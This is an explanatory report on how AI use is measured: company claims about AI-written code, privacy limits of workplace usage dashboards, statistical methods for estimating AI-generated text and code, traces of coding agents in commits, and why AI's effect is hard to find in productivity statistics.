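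The same problem affects Anthropic's claims about output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, Montoro reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much. Output may have grown that quickly, but the figures for the typical and average engineer can differ widely if a few engineers run many agents, and contributed code may include code that the company never merged. Anthropic said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

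Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an earlier claim with a similar problem, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams, and that AI's share of merged lines across the company was closer to 50%. These companies at least have records of which tool wrote a change, but outsiders with only the finished code have to infer it.

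### Can employers measure AI use without watching individuals?

The detailed data behind workplace counts also let an employer monitor its staff. Microsoft's usage report shows how many prompts each licensed employee submitted and when they last used Copilot in each program. Microsoft hides the names by default, but an administrator can display them. At Google, managers already consider AI use in some performance reviews, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

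Scoring individuals can also distort the data. Employees who know their manager counts prompts can submit pointless ones, which would make AI use look deeper than it is. Others may fear that using AI makes them look replaceable. They can use a personal account instead, and their AI use would then be missing from the employer's records.

In reply, Young proposes measuring only groups. Finding out whether AI has changed how a department works doesn't require a score for each person. Young recommends reporting no results for groups of fewer than 50 users, and argues that works councils and privacy offices would rightly reject individual scores. Dillon and colleagues' trial supports the basic point, since they measured Copilot's effects by comparing groups, without reading anyone's emails.

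But group reporting only limits what managers see. The software still collects data on each person, and Young's own program has to place each person in a stage before it can add up the group. A minimum group size can also fail to protect people if the totals include hidden groups, as they do in Microsoft's dashboard. If a department has 60 active users and its two visible teams have 40 and 17, anyone can work out that the hidden third team has three. To prevent this, the employer would have to hide a second team's figure or round the totals.

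## Can AI use be detected in finished text and code?

Researchers can estimate how much public text and code people produced with AI, but they usually can't tell which documents AI helped with or which program supplied it. They study finished work because they can do so without the software maker's permission and without relying on users to remember whether they used AI. For example, anyone can read a bank customer's complaint on a government website, whether the customer used a chatbot, a writing assistant in an email program, or no AI.

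This approach misses a lot of embedded AI. Most of what people make with office software stays private, so the furniture wholesaler's workbooks and refund letters will never appear in a public collection. Signs of AI in a published text also don't show whether the writer used a standalone AI product or AI built into host software.

### Estimating the AI share of a collection

If a word like "pivotal" suddenly becomes twice as common across thousands of documents, something has changed the way people write them, even though the word's appearance in one sentence is hardly evidence that AI wrote it. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such changes to estimate the AI share of four kinds of text between 2022 and 2024, without judging any single document.

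They treat each collection as a mixture of human and AI-modified sentences. If α is the AI-modified share, the probability of finding a particular sentence x in the collection is:

(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

P(x) is the probability of the sentence in human writing, and Q(x) is its probability in AI-modified writing. Liang and colleagues estimated P from the word frequencies of texts written before ChatGPT. For Q, they had a model reduce such texts to bullet points and then expand the bullet points into full text. They then estimated α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed text most probable.

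The calculation is easy with a single word. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI-modified ones, and researchers find it in 3.6% of the sentences in a new collection:

α = (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.20

Other words would give somewhat different answers, so the method uses a whole vocabulary. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) describes the calculation and applies it to research papers. For each sentence, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the words that appear by the probabilities that the other words don't appear. They do this with both human and AI word frequencies, then find the α that best fits all the sentences together.

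*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), which introduced the estimator, includes a proof of an upper limit on its random error. Using four times as many sentences halves this limit, but the limit grows as human and AI writing become more alike. The proof also assumes that researchers know P and Q exactly, so even a huge sample can't make up for the wrong reference texts.

### What the mixture method found

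The table shows the latest estimates from Liang and colleagues. The last column is a rough correction for errors in their own tests.

| Type of text | Data end | Estimated AI share | Corrected for test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 17.7% | about 16% |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | about 21% |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.5% | about 13% |
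| Job postings by small firms | October 2023 | 5–10% | 1–2 points lower |
| United Nations press releases | September 2024 | 13.7% | about 11% |

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed known amounts of AI text into human text written before ChatGPT. The method overestimated the AI share in every test, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. For example, it estimated an AI share of 1.8% for a set of complaints that contained no AI text.

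Liang and colleagues nevertheless suggest treating their results as a lower bound, because they can't reliably detect AI text that people edited heavily or that came from a model good at imitating human writing. The tests don't measure how much of this text the method misses. Nobody has shown that it exceeds the two or three percentage points the method adds by mistake, though it easily could.

The percentages are shares of sentences, although the paper's summary presents them as shares of complaints and press releases. If 18% of sentences in complaints are AI-modified, AI could have written 18% of the complaints in full, or half the sentences in each of 36% of them. The study's definition of AI-modified text excludes spelling and grammar corrections, which are among the most common uses of embedded AI.

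The summary also dates the job-posting result to late 2024, but those data end a year earlier. The result covers only 1.4 million postings from small firms. In the full set of 304 million, the AI share was 3–4%, and that probably includes some false positives. Among small firms, the AI share was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

Some kinds of text show few signs of AI use. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reviews informal analyses that found signs of AI use in federal court opinions and executives' prepared remarks to investors, but few in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies may avoid using AI for legal documents, or the standard wording of these filings may hide its use.

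### Counting words that suddenly became common

The mixture method needs samples of AI writing, so researchers have to guess which models people use and what they ask for. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) avoid this guess by adapting a method that statisticians used to estimate the Covid pandemic's death toll, which compared actual deaths with the number expected without the pandemic.

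For each word, Kobak and colleagues calculate the share of abstracts (the summaries at the start of research papers) that contain it. They extend the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and subtract:

Excess = observed share − expected share

An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), reports that "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, though the word is rare. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts had gone through a language model. During the pandemic, the excess words were mostly related to the pandemic itself, such as "respiratory". In 2024, almost all of them were related to style, and two-thirds were verbs.

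Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group, instead of one particular word, raises the minimum estimate. In the published version of their paper, Kobak and colleagues use this method to estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 went through a language model, and up to 40% in some subgroups. Their data cover more than 15 million abstracts since 2010.

The same method gives much higher figures for recent Korean research. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), at least 7.8% of abstracts went through a language model in 2024, at least 20.6% in 2025 and at least 33.0% in 2026. The researchers chose their marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so they couldn't get a high result merely by picking words that happened to be common in the journals they measured.

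The Korean study also shows that an estimate based on a single word can fall far below the true share. When the researchers had a GPT model write abstracts, its most common marker word, the Korean for "in particular", appeared in only 47% of them. Even if that model had written every abstract in Korea, an estimate based on that word alone would have put the minimum share below 50%. The 2026 estimate uses 47 words, which narrows the gap, but it still misses any abstract that contains none of them.

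Comparisons between countries are less reliable than the overall minimum. In the earlier version of the biomedical study, the excess was at most 4 points in the United Kingdom and Australia but above 15 in China, South Korea and Taiwan. The gap may arise because researchers in those three places use AI more, for example to write in English. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use it just as often and be better at noticing and deleting its unnatural words.

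### Correcting a detector's mistakes

A detector is a program that classifies individual texts as human-written or AI-written. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applies one to summaries of research projects funded by Japanese government grants. The detector classified 2,321 of the 12,101 summaries from fiscal year 2026 (19.2%) as AI-generated, compared with almost none in 2022. A mixture estimate for the same summaries gave a different level but a similar trend, with little change until 2024 and a sharp rise in 2026.

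The share that a detector flags isn't the true share, because detectors miss some AI texts and flag some human ones. If the researcher knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of texts, catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 18%

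Now suppose people switch to newer models whose writing is harder to recognise, and the catch rate falls to 60%. If the detector still flags 20% of texts, the true share is higher:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 27%

A researcher who kept using the old catch rate would report no change, although AI writing had grown by half.

The largest recent estimate depends heavily on this kind of correction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites.

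Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag only 1% of human-written test texts. On real web pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. A researcher who assumed the 5% false-positive rate and 90% catch rate from the example above would have estimated that 28% of those old bilingual pages were AI-written. Visokay and colleagues instead used the old pages to estimate a separate false-positive rate for each kind of page.

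The catch rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to contain AI text. The main detector caught 72% of fully AI-written texts in one English test set but only 36% in a set of other languages. A commercial detector from the same developer caught 71% of those non-English texts, so much of what the first one missed was detectable. If Visokay and colleagues had included texts from the detector's training collection in their test set, its apparent catch rate would have risen from about 73% to 90%, and their estimate of the AI share would have been roughly 20% too low.

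Their results also cast doubt on the idea that AI writing had levelled off. Liang and colleagues found rapid growth in 2023 and little afterwards in most of their data. They thought this could mean either that use had stabilised or that AI text had become harder to recognise. On the web, the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. The two findings may both be right, because web pages and consumer complaints are different kinds of text. But a plateau in one kind of text in 2024 is weak evidence about how far AI has spread by now.

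### When is a text estimate a lower bound?

All these methods compare new writing with older samples, which causes problems as models change. Liang and colleagues made their main AI samples with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. When they used a model from August 2024 instead, the estimates for press releases rose slightly. Visokay and colleagues take some of their catch rates from test sets of 2023-era AI writing and apply them to pages from 2026. Their 24% estimate is too low if the detector catches less of today's AI text than it caught in those sets. It is too high if the detector catches more, which is possible because its developers trained it partly on newer models' output.

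Editing makes detectors less accurate, some much more than others. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written with current models, which had typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. One detector flagged 94% of the texts and the other only 34%, though the two had performed almost equally well on English text written entirely by AI. AI use would presumably be even harder to detect in a letter where AI changed only one sentence.

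People may also pick up AI phrasing without using AI. Someone who reads AI-written summaries every day may start to write "crucial" and "insights" more often, and the excess-vocabulary method would count their abstracts as AI-processed. If this explained 3 of the 13.5 percentage points that Kobak and colleagues found, the minimum share of AI-processed abstracts would be 10.5%. Picking up phrasing this way seems unlikely to explain most of a rise that happened within about two years, but it becomes a more plausible explanation with every year that people read AI text.

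Old texts can't show how much human writing has changed, because they date from before there was much AI writing to imitate. The mixture method can't either, because it would attribute some of the new human style to AI. Researchers would need new writing they knew to be human, such as essays written under supervision. The test set of co-written texts also includes 95 essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote without AI, but these are far too few to represent all human writing.

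The excess-vocabulary result is a lower bound only if word use would have kept following the old trend without AI. A raw detector count is a lower bound only if missed AI texts outnumber wrongly flagged human texts. An estimate corrected for both kinds of error is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because a mistake in either error rate could make it too high or too low.

Reference texts also have to match the writers being studied. A pooled sample of human writing could make an ordinary phrase in one country's research look like a sign of AI. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* therefore estimates the AI share for each country and field twice, once with pooled reference texts and once with texts from that group. It also runs both versions on papers from 2021, where any apparent AI use is probably an error.

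### How much public code AI writes

Researchers can look for signs of AI use in the style of the code itself, as they do with text, or in records that a coding tool left when someone saved the work.

For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions in the programming language Python by their style. A function is a self-contained piece of a program that does one job. They applied the classifier to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

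That figure is for the end of 2024, although the paper appeared in 2026 and describes it as current. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the institute that led the research, puts the American share at about 5% in 2022. Later shares in other countries were 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. AI accounted for 37% of the code of less experienced programmers and 27% of the code of experienced ones.

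AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the present share is probably much higher. But the 29% covers only code in one language on a public site, so it can't be used to check the shares that Google and Anthropic report for code inside their own companies.

### Traces left by coding tools

Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records a set of changes, its author and a short message. Some AI tools add their own name to this record. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories, the folders that hold a project's files and history, for four kinds of trace left by AI tools. The table gives an example of each, using data from December 2024.

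| Kind of trace | Example of a tool | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| A user account that belongs to the tool | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| A phrase in the commit message | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| A tag after the developer's own name | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| A settings file in the project | Cursor | 28,909 projects, but no commits |

Most earlier studies relied on one kind of trace, which can miss nearly all AI use. By October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus had found 850,157 commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Only 28,154 of them (3.3%) listed Claude Code's user account as the author. They found nearly all the rest through phrases in the commit messages, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

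Where researchers look also affects which tool seems most popular. Many projects review changes through pull requests, in which someone proposes a set of commits for the project to accept. In a separate dataset of pull requests by AI agents, OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 and Claude Code had 5,137. In the commit records, Codex had 843 and Claude Code had 850,157. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex usually works through pull requests, and when a project accepts a pull request, it often combines the commits into a single new commit that doesn't name the tool. Claude Code usually commits its changes directly.

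Khosravani and Mockus treat their combined count as a lower bound because it misses AI use that left none of the traces they searched for. But when they checked 495 matches by hand, only the matches on tool-owned accounts were always correct. Matches on phrases in commit messages were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data, and some matches on developers' names were people called Claude. Because the published total includes wrong matches, it may not be a lower bound for every tool, though the number of correct matches is.

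A settings file is also weak evidence of use, because a team can add one and then stop using the tool. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude settings file in the April 2026 data, 63.6% also had at least one commit that named Claude. The others may have used Claude without naming it in a commit, or may not have used it at all.

In projects where Khosravani and Mockus found some AI commits, those made up only 6.7% of commits in March 2026, excluding routine automated ones. Daniotti and colleagues had attributed 29% of American Python functions to AI more than a year earlier. The figures should not match, because commits and functions are different units and the studies cover different countries and languages. But AI is unlikely to have done so much less of the work in 2026, and unmarked AI use probably explains much of the difference.

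Researchers who study the quality of AI code often accept this undercount to be more certain who wrote the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits whose records explicitly named an AI tool, and they say that these don't cover all AI-assisted changes. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for comments in which programmers credited AI, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and found 19,816 files. Such collections are useful for studying AI code but are a poor measure of how common it is, since most programmers have no reason to write such a comment.

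### Why autocomplete is the hardest case

When a programmer accepts an autocomplete suggestion, the code editor saves it under the programmer's name. In the December 2024 data, Khosravani and Mockus found settings files for GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool, in 92,276 projects. However, they found traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. They found no commit traces of the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf.

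GitHub also sells a Copilot agent that completes whole tasks and signs its commits. By October 2025, the agent had made more than 1.1 million commits. If programmers moved from autocomplete to the agent, the commit record would show a sudden rise in AI use, even though they had been using AI all along.

Classifiers have trouble detecting autocomplete because it rarely writes a complete function or document. Mao and colleagues distinguish AI-generated code, which AI wrote entirely, from AI-involved code, which mixes AI's edits with human work. They say that accurately separating the two in real projects is "difficult if not impossible". If a programmer accepts five suggestions in a 20-line function and then changes two of them, the function is AI-involved, but a classifier still has to label it either human or AI.

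Autocomplete in an email program is harder still to detect. It tries to predict what the writer is about to type, so a good suggestion is one the writer might well have typed anyway. If the program completes "Thanks for getting back to" with "me so quickly", nothing in the finished sentence distinguishes it from millions that people typed in full. Autocomplete could therefore save people a great deal of typing without changing the statistics of their writing. In the mixture formula, P and Q become almost the same, and no amount of text will give a useful estimate of α.

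Khosravani and Mockus want a standard label in commits to record AI's involvement. That would help with agents, which make whole commits and can sign them. For autocomplete, a yes-or-no label would soon appear on almost every commit by anyone who left the feature on, whether it had written half the code or finished one variable name. A more useful label would record how much of the code came from accepted suggestions, and only the editor has that information when the programmer saves the work.

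## Why is AI hard to find in productivity statistics?

AI is hard to find in productivity statistics mainly because its effect so far is probably smaller than the normal fluctuations in the figures. Some gains go unmeasured, but fewer measurement problems hide AI's effect on the national figures than people often think.

In one way, productivity statistics suit embedded AI better than surveys or text analysis do. They compare what businesses produce with the hours people work, so nobody has to notice the AI for its effect to be counted. If autocomplete helps the furniture wholesaler's staff handle more orders in the same working day, productivity rises. But the figures don't identify the cause, so economists have to infer it.

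### How economists calculate productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. Its growth is roughly the growth in output minus the growth in hours. The headline American figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses outside farming. It leaves out government, so a state-school teacher who plans lessons in half the time doesn't affect it.

Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes that effect by subtracting the contribution of capital as well as labour:

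TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and labour receives 60% of income:

Labour productivity growth: 3 − 1 = 2%

TFP growth: 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 0.8%

The other 1.2 points of labour productivity growth come from having more capital for each hour of work. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, which can raise labour productivity even if AI hasn't helped anyone outside them. TFP accounts for the added capital, but it depends on estimates of how much capital businesses use, and it is published late. The results for 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* came out in November 2026.

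### The latest American figures

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, which would amount to 3.6% if that pace lasted a year. Productivity was 2.1% higher than in the third quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics used this figure in its headline, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

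Quarterly productivity figures change a lot after publication. Newsroom America gave second-quarter growth as 1.4% in August and again on 3 September, but by 5 November it had been revised to 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The 3.6% reported for the third quarter was also a first estimate. It beat the 2.8% forecast by 0.8 percentage points, about the same as the 0.7-point revision to the second quarter.

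### Has AI already raised productivity?

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who co-founded an AI consulting firm, is the best-known economist to see AI in these figures. In February 2026 he pointed out that revised data had removed about 403,000 jobs from the American payroll count while estimates of output stayed high, which implies higher productivity. According to The Decoder, he put productivity growth in 2025 at around 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade, and argued that businesses were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI.

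Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had doubted that AI was visible in the national data, changed his mind in March. Imas gives Furman's evidence in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to that month. Productivity had grown by 2.8% over one year, 2.5% a year over two years and 2.2% a year over six. The level of productivity was 2.2% higher than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic. Imas also sees signs of AI gains in the revised figures.

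Carollo and colleagues on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

Furman's own numbers give them some support. If productivity grew by 2.2% a year over six years and 2.5% a year over the last two, it grew by about 2% a year over the first four, from late 2019 to late 2023. ChatGPT was released only in the last of those four years. Growth over the final two years was faster by about half a percentage point a year, and AI would explain only part of that increase, along with everything else that changed.

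The argument from jobs and output has also weakened. Brynjolfsson used an estimate that output was growing at 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, which would imply very fast productivity growth with so little hiring. The published figure for the quarter was 1.8% (Frey 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*). Growth over a full year has since slowed from Furman's 2.8% to 2.1%. Brynjolfsson had said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and the data since then don't clearly show them.

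Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. That measure had grown by only 0.2% in a year. Frey calls it labour productivity, but the source page is for the bank's series on total factor productivity (TFP). If the 0.2% is TFP growth, it doesn't contradict the higher labour productivity figures, but suggests that much of the growth in them came from extra capital and from working people and machines harder.

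Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries with more AI adoption. But a small set of industries accounts for most of the national gain since late 2022, and AI adoption explains little of the shift.

Information, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, is one of the fastest-growing sectors. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The note describes AI as a possible cause. The sector's growth has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so only about 6 percentage points of the latest rise are unusual.

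The sector has only 1.8% of employment, but the note's data imply that each of its workers produces about four times the national average. That would give it roughly 7% of output, so the unusual growth could have added about 0.4 points to the national figure:

0.07 × 6 ≈ 0.4

That is large enough to matter, but a data centre employs few people and rents out very expensive machines, so output per worker in the sector would jump during a data-centre boom even if no publisher or telephone company used AI. To separate the effect of the boom from the effect of using AI, the St. Louis Fed would need to compare data processing with the rest of the sector, and look at TFP as well as output per worker. Until someone does, this is better evidence that companies are producing AI than that AI is making other work more productive.

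### Slow reorganisation and the J-curve

Computers also spread at first without a visible gain in productivity. In 1987, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a remark that Fortune (2026) applies to AI. This became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth then rose to about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before slowing again.

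Electricity took even longer. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that reorganising factories around electric power was "far from automatic". The change wasn't complete until the 1940s.

The productivity J-curve, a theory by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why measured productivity might fall at first. Firms that adopt a major technology spend time on training, new procedures and better data. This work has lasting value, but official figures count its cost and mostly leave out that value.

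Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a week and produce $50,000 of output, or $50 an hour. The firm moves 100 of those hours to cleaning up its records so that an AI system can use them. Output falls to $45,000 and measured productivity falls to $45 an hour, even though the cleanup will help raise output later. A year later everyone is back at their usual work, and the new system helps them produce $57,500 a week, or $57.50 an hour. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point but only 15% higher than before the project, so growth measured from the low point overstates how fast productivity improved.

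The mismeasurement can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put the level of total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure.

If the theory is right about AI, firms that invest more in training and data should gain more from it, perhaps after an initial dip. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues' study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 supports the link between investment and gains. Imas reports that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Each additional percentage point of spending on training raised the gain by 5.9 points, and spending on software and data raised it by 2.4 points. The training figure is larger than the whole average effect, so it may partly reflect good managers, who train their staff and would have done well anyway.

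The national data don't show the dip that the theory predicts. Productivity grew at a healthy rate throughout the supposed investment phase, so the theory holds only on the extra assumption that growth would otherwise have been even faster. The theory is also too easy to fit to the data afterwards, because an economist can attribute flat productivity to ongoing investment and rising productivity to the results of earlier investment. For a fair test, economists would have to name in advance the firms that are investing and the date by which their output should rise.

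Embedded AI should fit the theory less well than other AI. The wholesaler didn't redesign anything when an assistant appeared in Excel, so little investment went unmeasured. There is also less reason to expect a large delayed gain, unless the firm later changes how it handles complaints. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, makes a related point in 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, that a capable model may achieve little in a large firm until the firm reorganises its data and gives the model access to the relevant background.

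### Prices, bundles and free features

Statisticians turn sales into output by removing price changes, which is difficult when a product improves. Suppose a software maker adds an AI assistant to its office package and raises the yearly price from $100 to $110. The maker's real output per customer stays the same if statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, but rises by 10% if they treat it as payment for a better product.

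Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features. Some of the recorded inflation may therefore reflect better software. Researchers could test this by comparing the prices of packages that were on sale at the same time with and without AI. This comparison won't work for a silent update, because the product improves while its name and price stay the same.

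Even a large error in software prices has less effect on the national total than it seems, because businesses buy much of the software. GDP counts the value that each firm adds, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A software subscription is normally one of those purchases. (Software that a firm buys outright and uses for years counts as investment, which is part of GDP.)

Suppose a software maker supplies one customer, a wholesaler with output of $300. The software is worth $110 at last year's prices, but statisticians record it as $100.

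| | Correct value | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker's output | $110 | $100 |
| Wholesaler's output minus software | $190 | $200 |
| Total | $300 | $300 |

The statistics count $10 of the software maker's output as the wholesaler's, but the total is right. Mismeasured software can therefore cause the statistics to understate national growth only when it goes to households, governments or foreign buyers, or counts as investment. If this error were common, economists could look for measured productivity that is too low among software makers and too high in the industries that buy the most from them.

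Bundling also makes it hard to attribute a gain to AI, because economists have no separate AI expense to compare with the buyer's output. Productivity statistics still include any real gain, but it looks like an unexplained improvement in wholesaling.

GDP misses the value of free features mostly when people use them outside work. Someone who uses a free translation tool to read a letter from a relative benefits, but GDP doesn't count the benefit because nothing was sold. Economists can estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up the tool for a month. A high answer would show that GDP misses something people value, but it wouldn't explain weak output per hour. When a firm's staff use the same tool at work and get more done, the extra output appears in the firm's sales.

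### Time saved without more output

Workers who use AI say it saves them time. In a 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, American users reported saving about 5–6% of their working hours. The average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%, or nearly seven minutes a day. The St. Louis Fed used such answers to estimate in 2025 that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.1–1.3% since ChatGPT's release.

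The effect on the statistics depends on what people do with the seven minutes. If they process more orders, output rises. If they go home early and are paid for less time, hours fall. Either way, output per hour rises. If they take a longer coffee break, neither output nor paid hours change. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* criticises some estimates for assuming that workers put all the saved time to productive use. In Microsoft's randomised Copilot trial, workers with a licence spent less time on email but didn't complete significantly more documents.

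In a larger Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI chatbots to official data on 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could affect. According to Imas, in firms that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 28% used it daily. In these firms, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Even if nobody else saved any time, the average saving across all their workers would be about 2.4% of an eight-hour day.

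Two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect from chatbots on earnings, wages or recorded hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Changes in total employment and pay were also similar at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. But about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's work, so some of the time they saved may have gone into those tasks.

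The study is strong evidence that the reported savings hadn't reached workers as higher pay or shorter hours. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because the records don't include what each worker produced. An employer could have received more work for the same pay. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents were common. The survey asked about chatbots, so it probably missed AI inside email and office programs.

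Some of the time savings may also be imaginary. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, then compared the times.

In one study, AI made programmers 19% slower. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the programmer would have guessed that it took about 1 hour 36 minutes.

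The 19% figure is a poor guide to current tools, since the trial tested only 16 people using AI from early 2025. Other experiments found gains. In three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI coding tool completed 26% more pull requests. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14–15% more problems an hour. The trial's more lasting result is that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI saves them time, and national estimates based on people's own reports have no safeguard against this error.

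Company executives may also overestimate how much AI raises productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that measured gains lag behind those that executives perceive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. But in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment in the past three years. The firms that talk about AI to investors may be unusual, or may have reasons to sound optimistic.

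A real time saving on one task can also be a smaller saving on the whole product. Suppose a developer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI halves that time. The week's work then takes 15% less time. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the saving would be only 30%, because meetings, reviews and decisions would take as long as before. If colleagues don't review code any faster, the team may not release its software any sooner.

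### How small the total effect could be

The effect of AI on a whole economy may be small even if every measurement is right. A standard rule gives the approximate gain in TFP:

Gain = share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If AI affects tasks that account for 5% of output and cuts their cost by 15%, the gain is:

0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75%

If an economy spends $100 and AI cuts the cost of $5 of that by 15%, people can use the 75 cents saved for something else. This reasoning assumes that they do use it, and that the savings are too small to change the rest of the economy much.

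A 0.75% gain over ten years adds less than 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. A revision to growth for the second quarter of 2026 changed the figure by 0.7 points, about nine times as much. More years of data help only if economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The pre-pandemic forecast that Furman used was wrong by 2.2% after six years, or almost 0.4 points a year. Economists can't detect an effect of less than 0.1 points a year using a forecast with that much error.

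The example's numbers are close to those MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used in a 2024 estimate. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his four inputs. AI could help with tasks worth 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of GDP. AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

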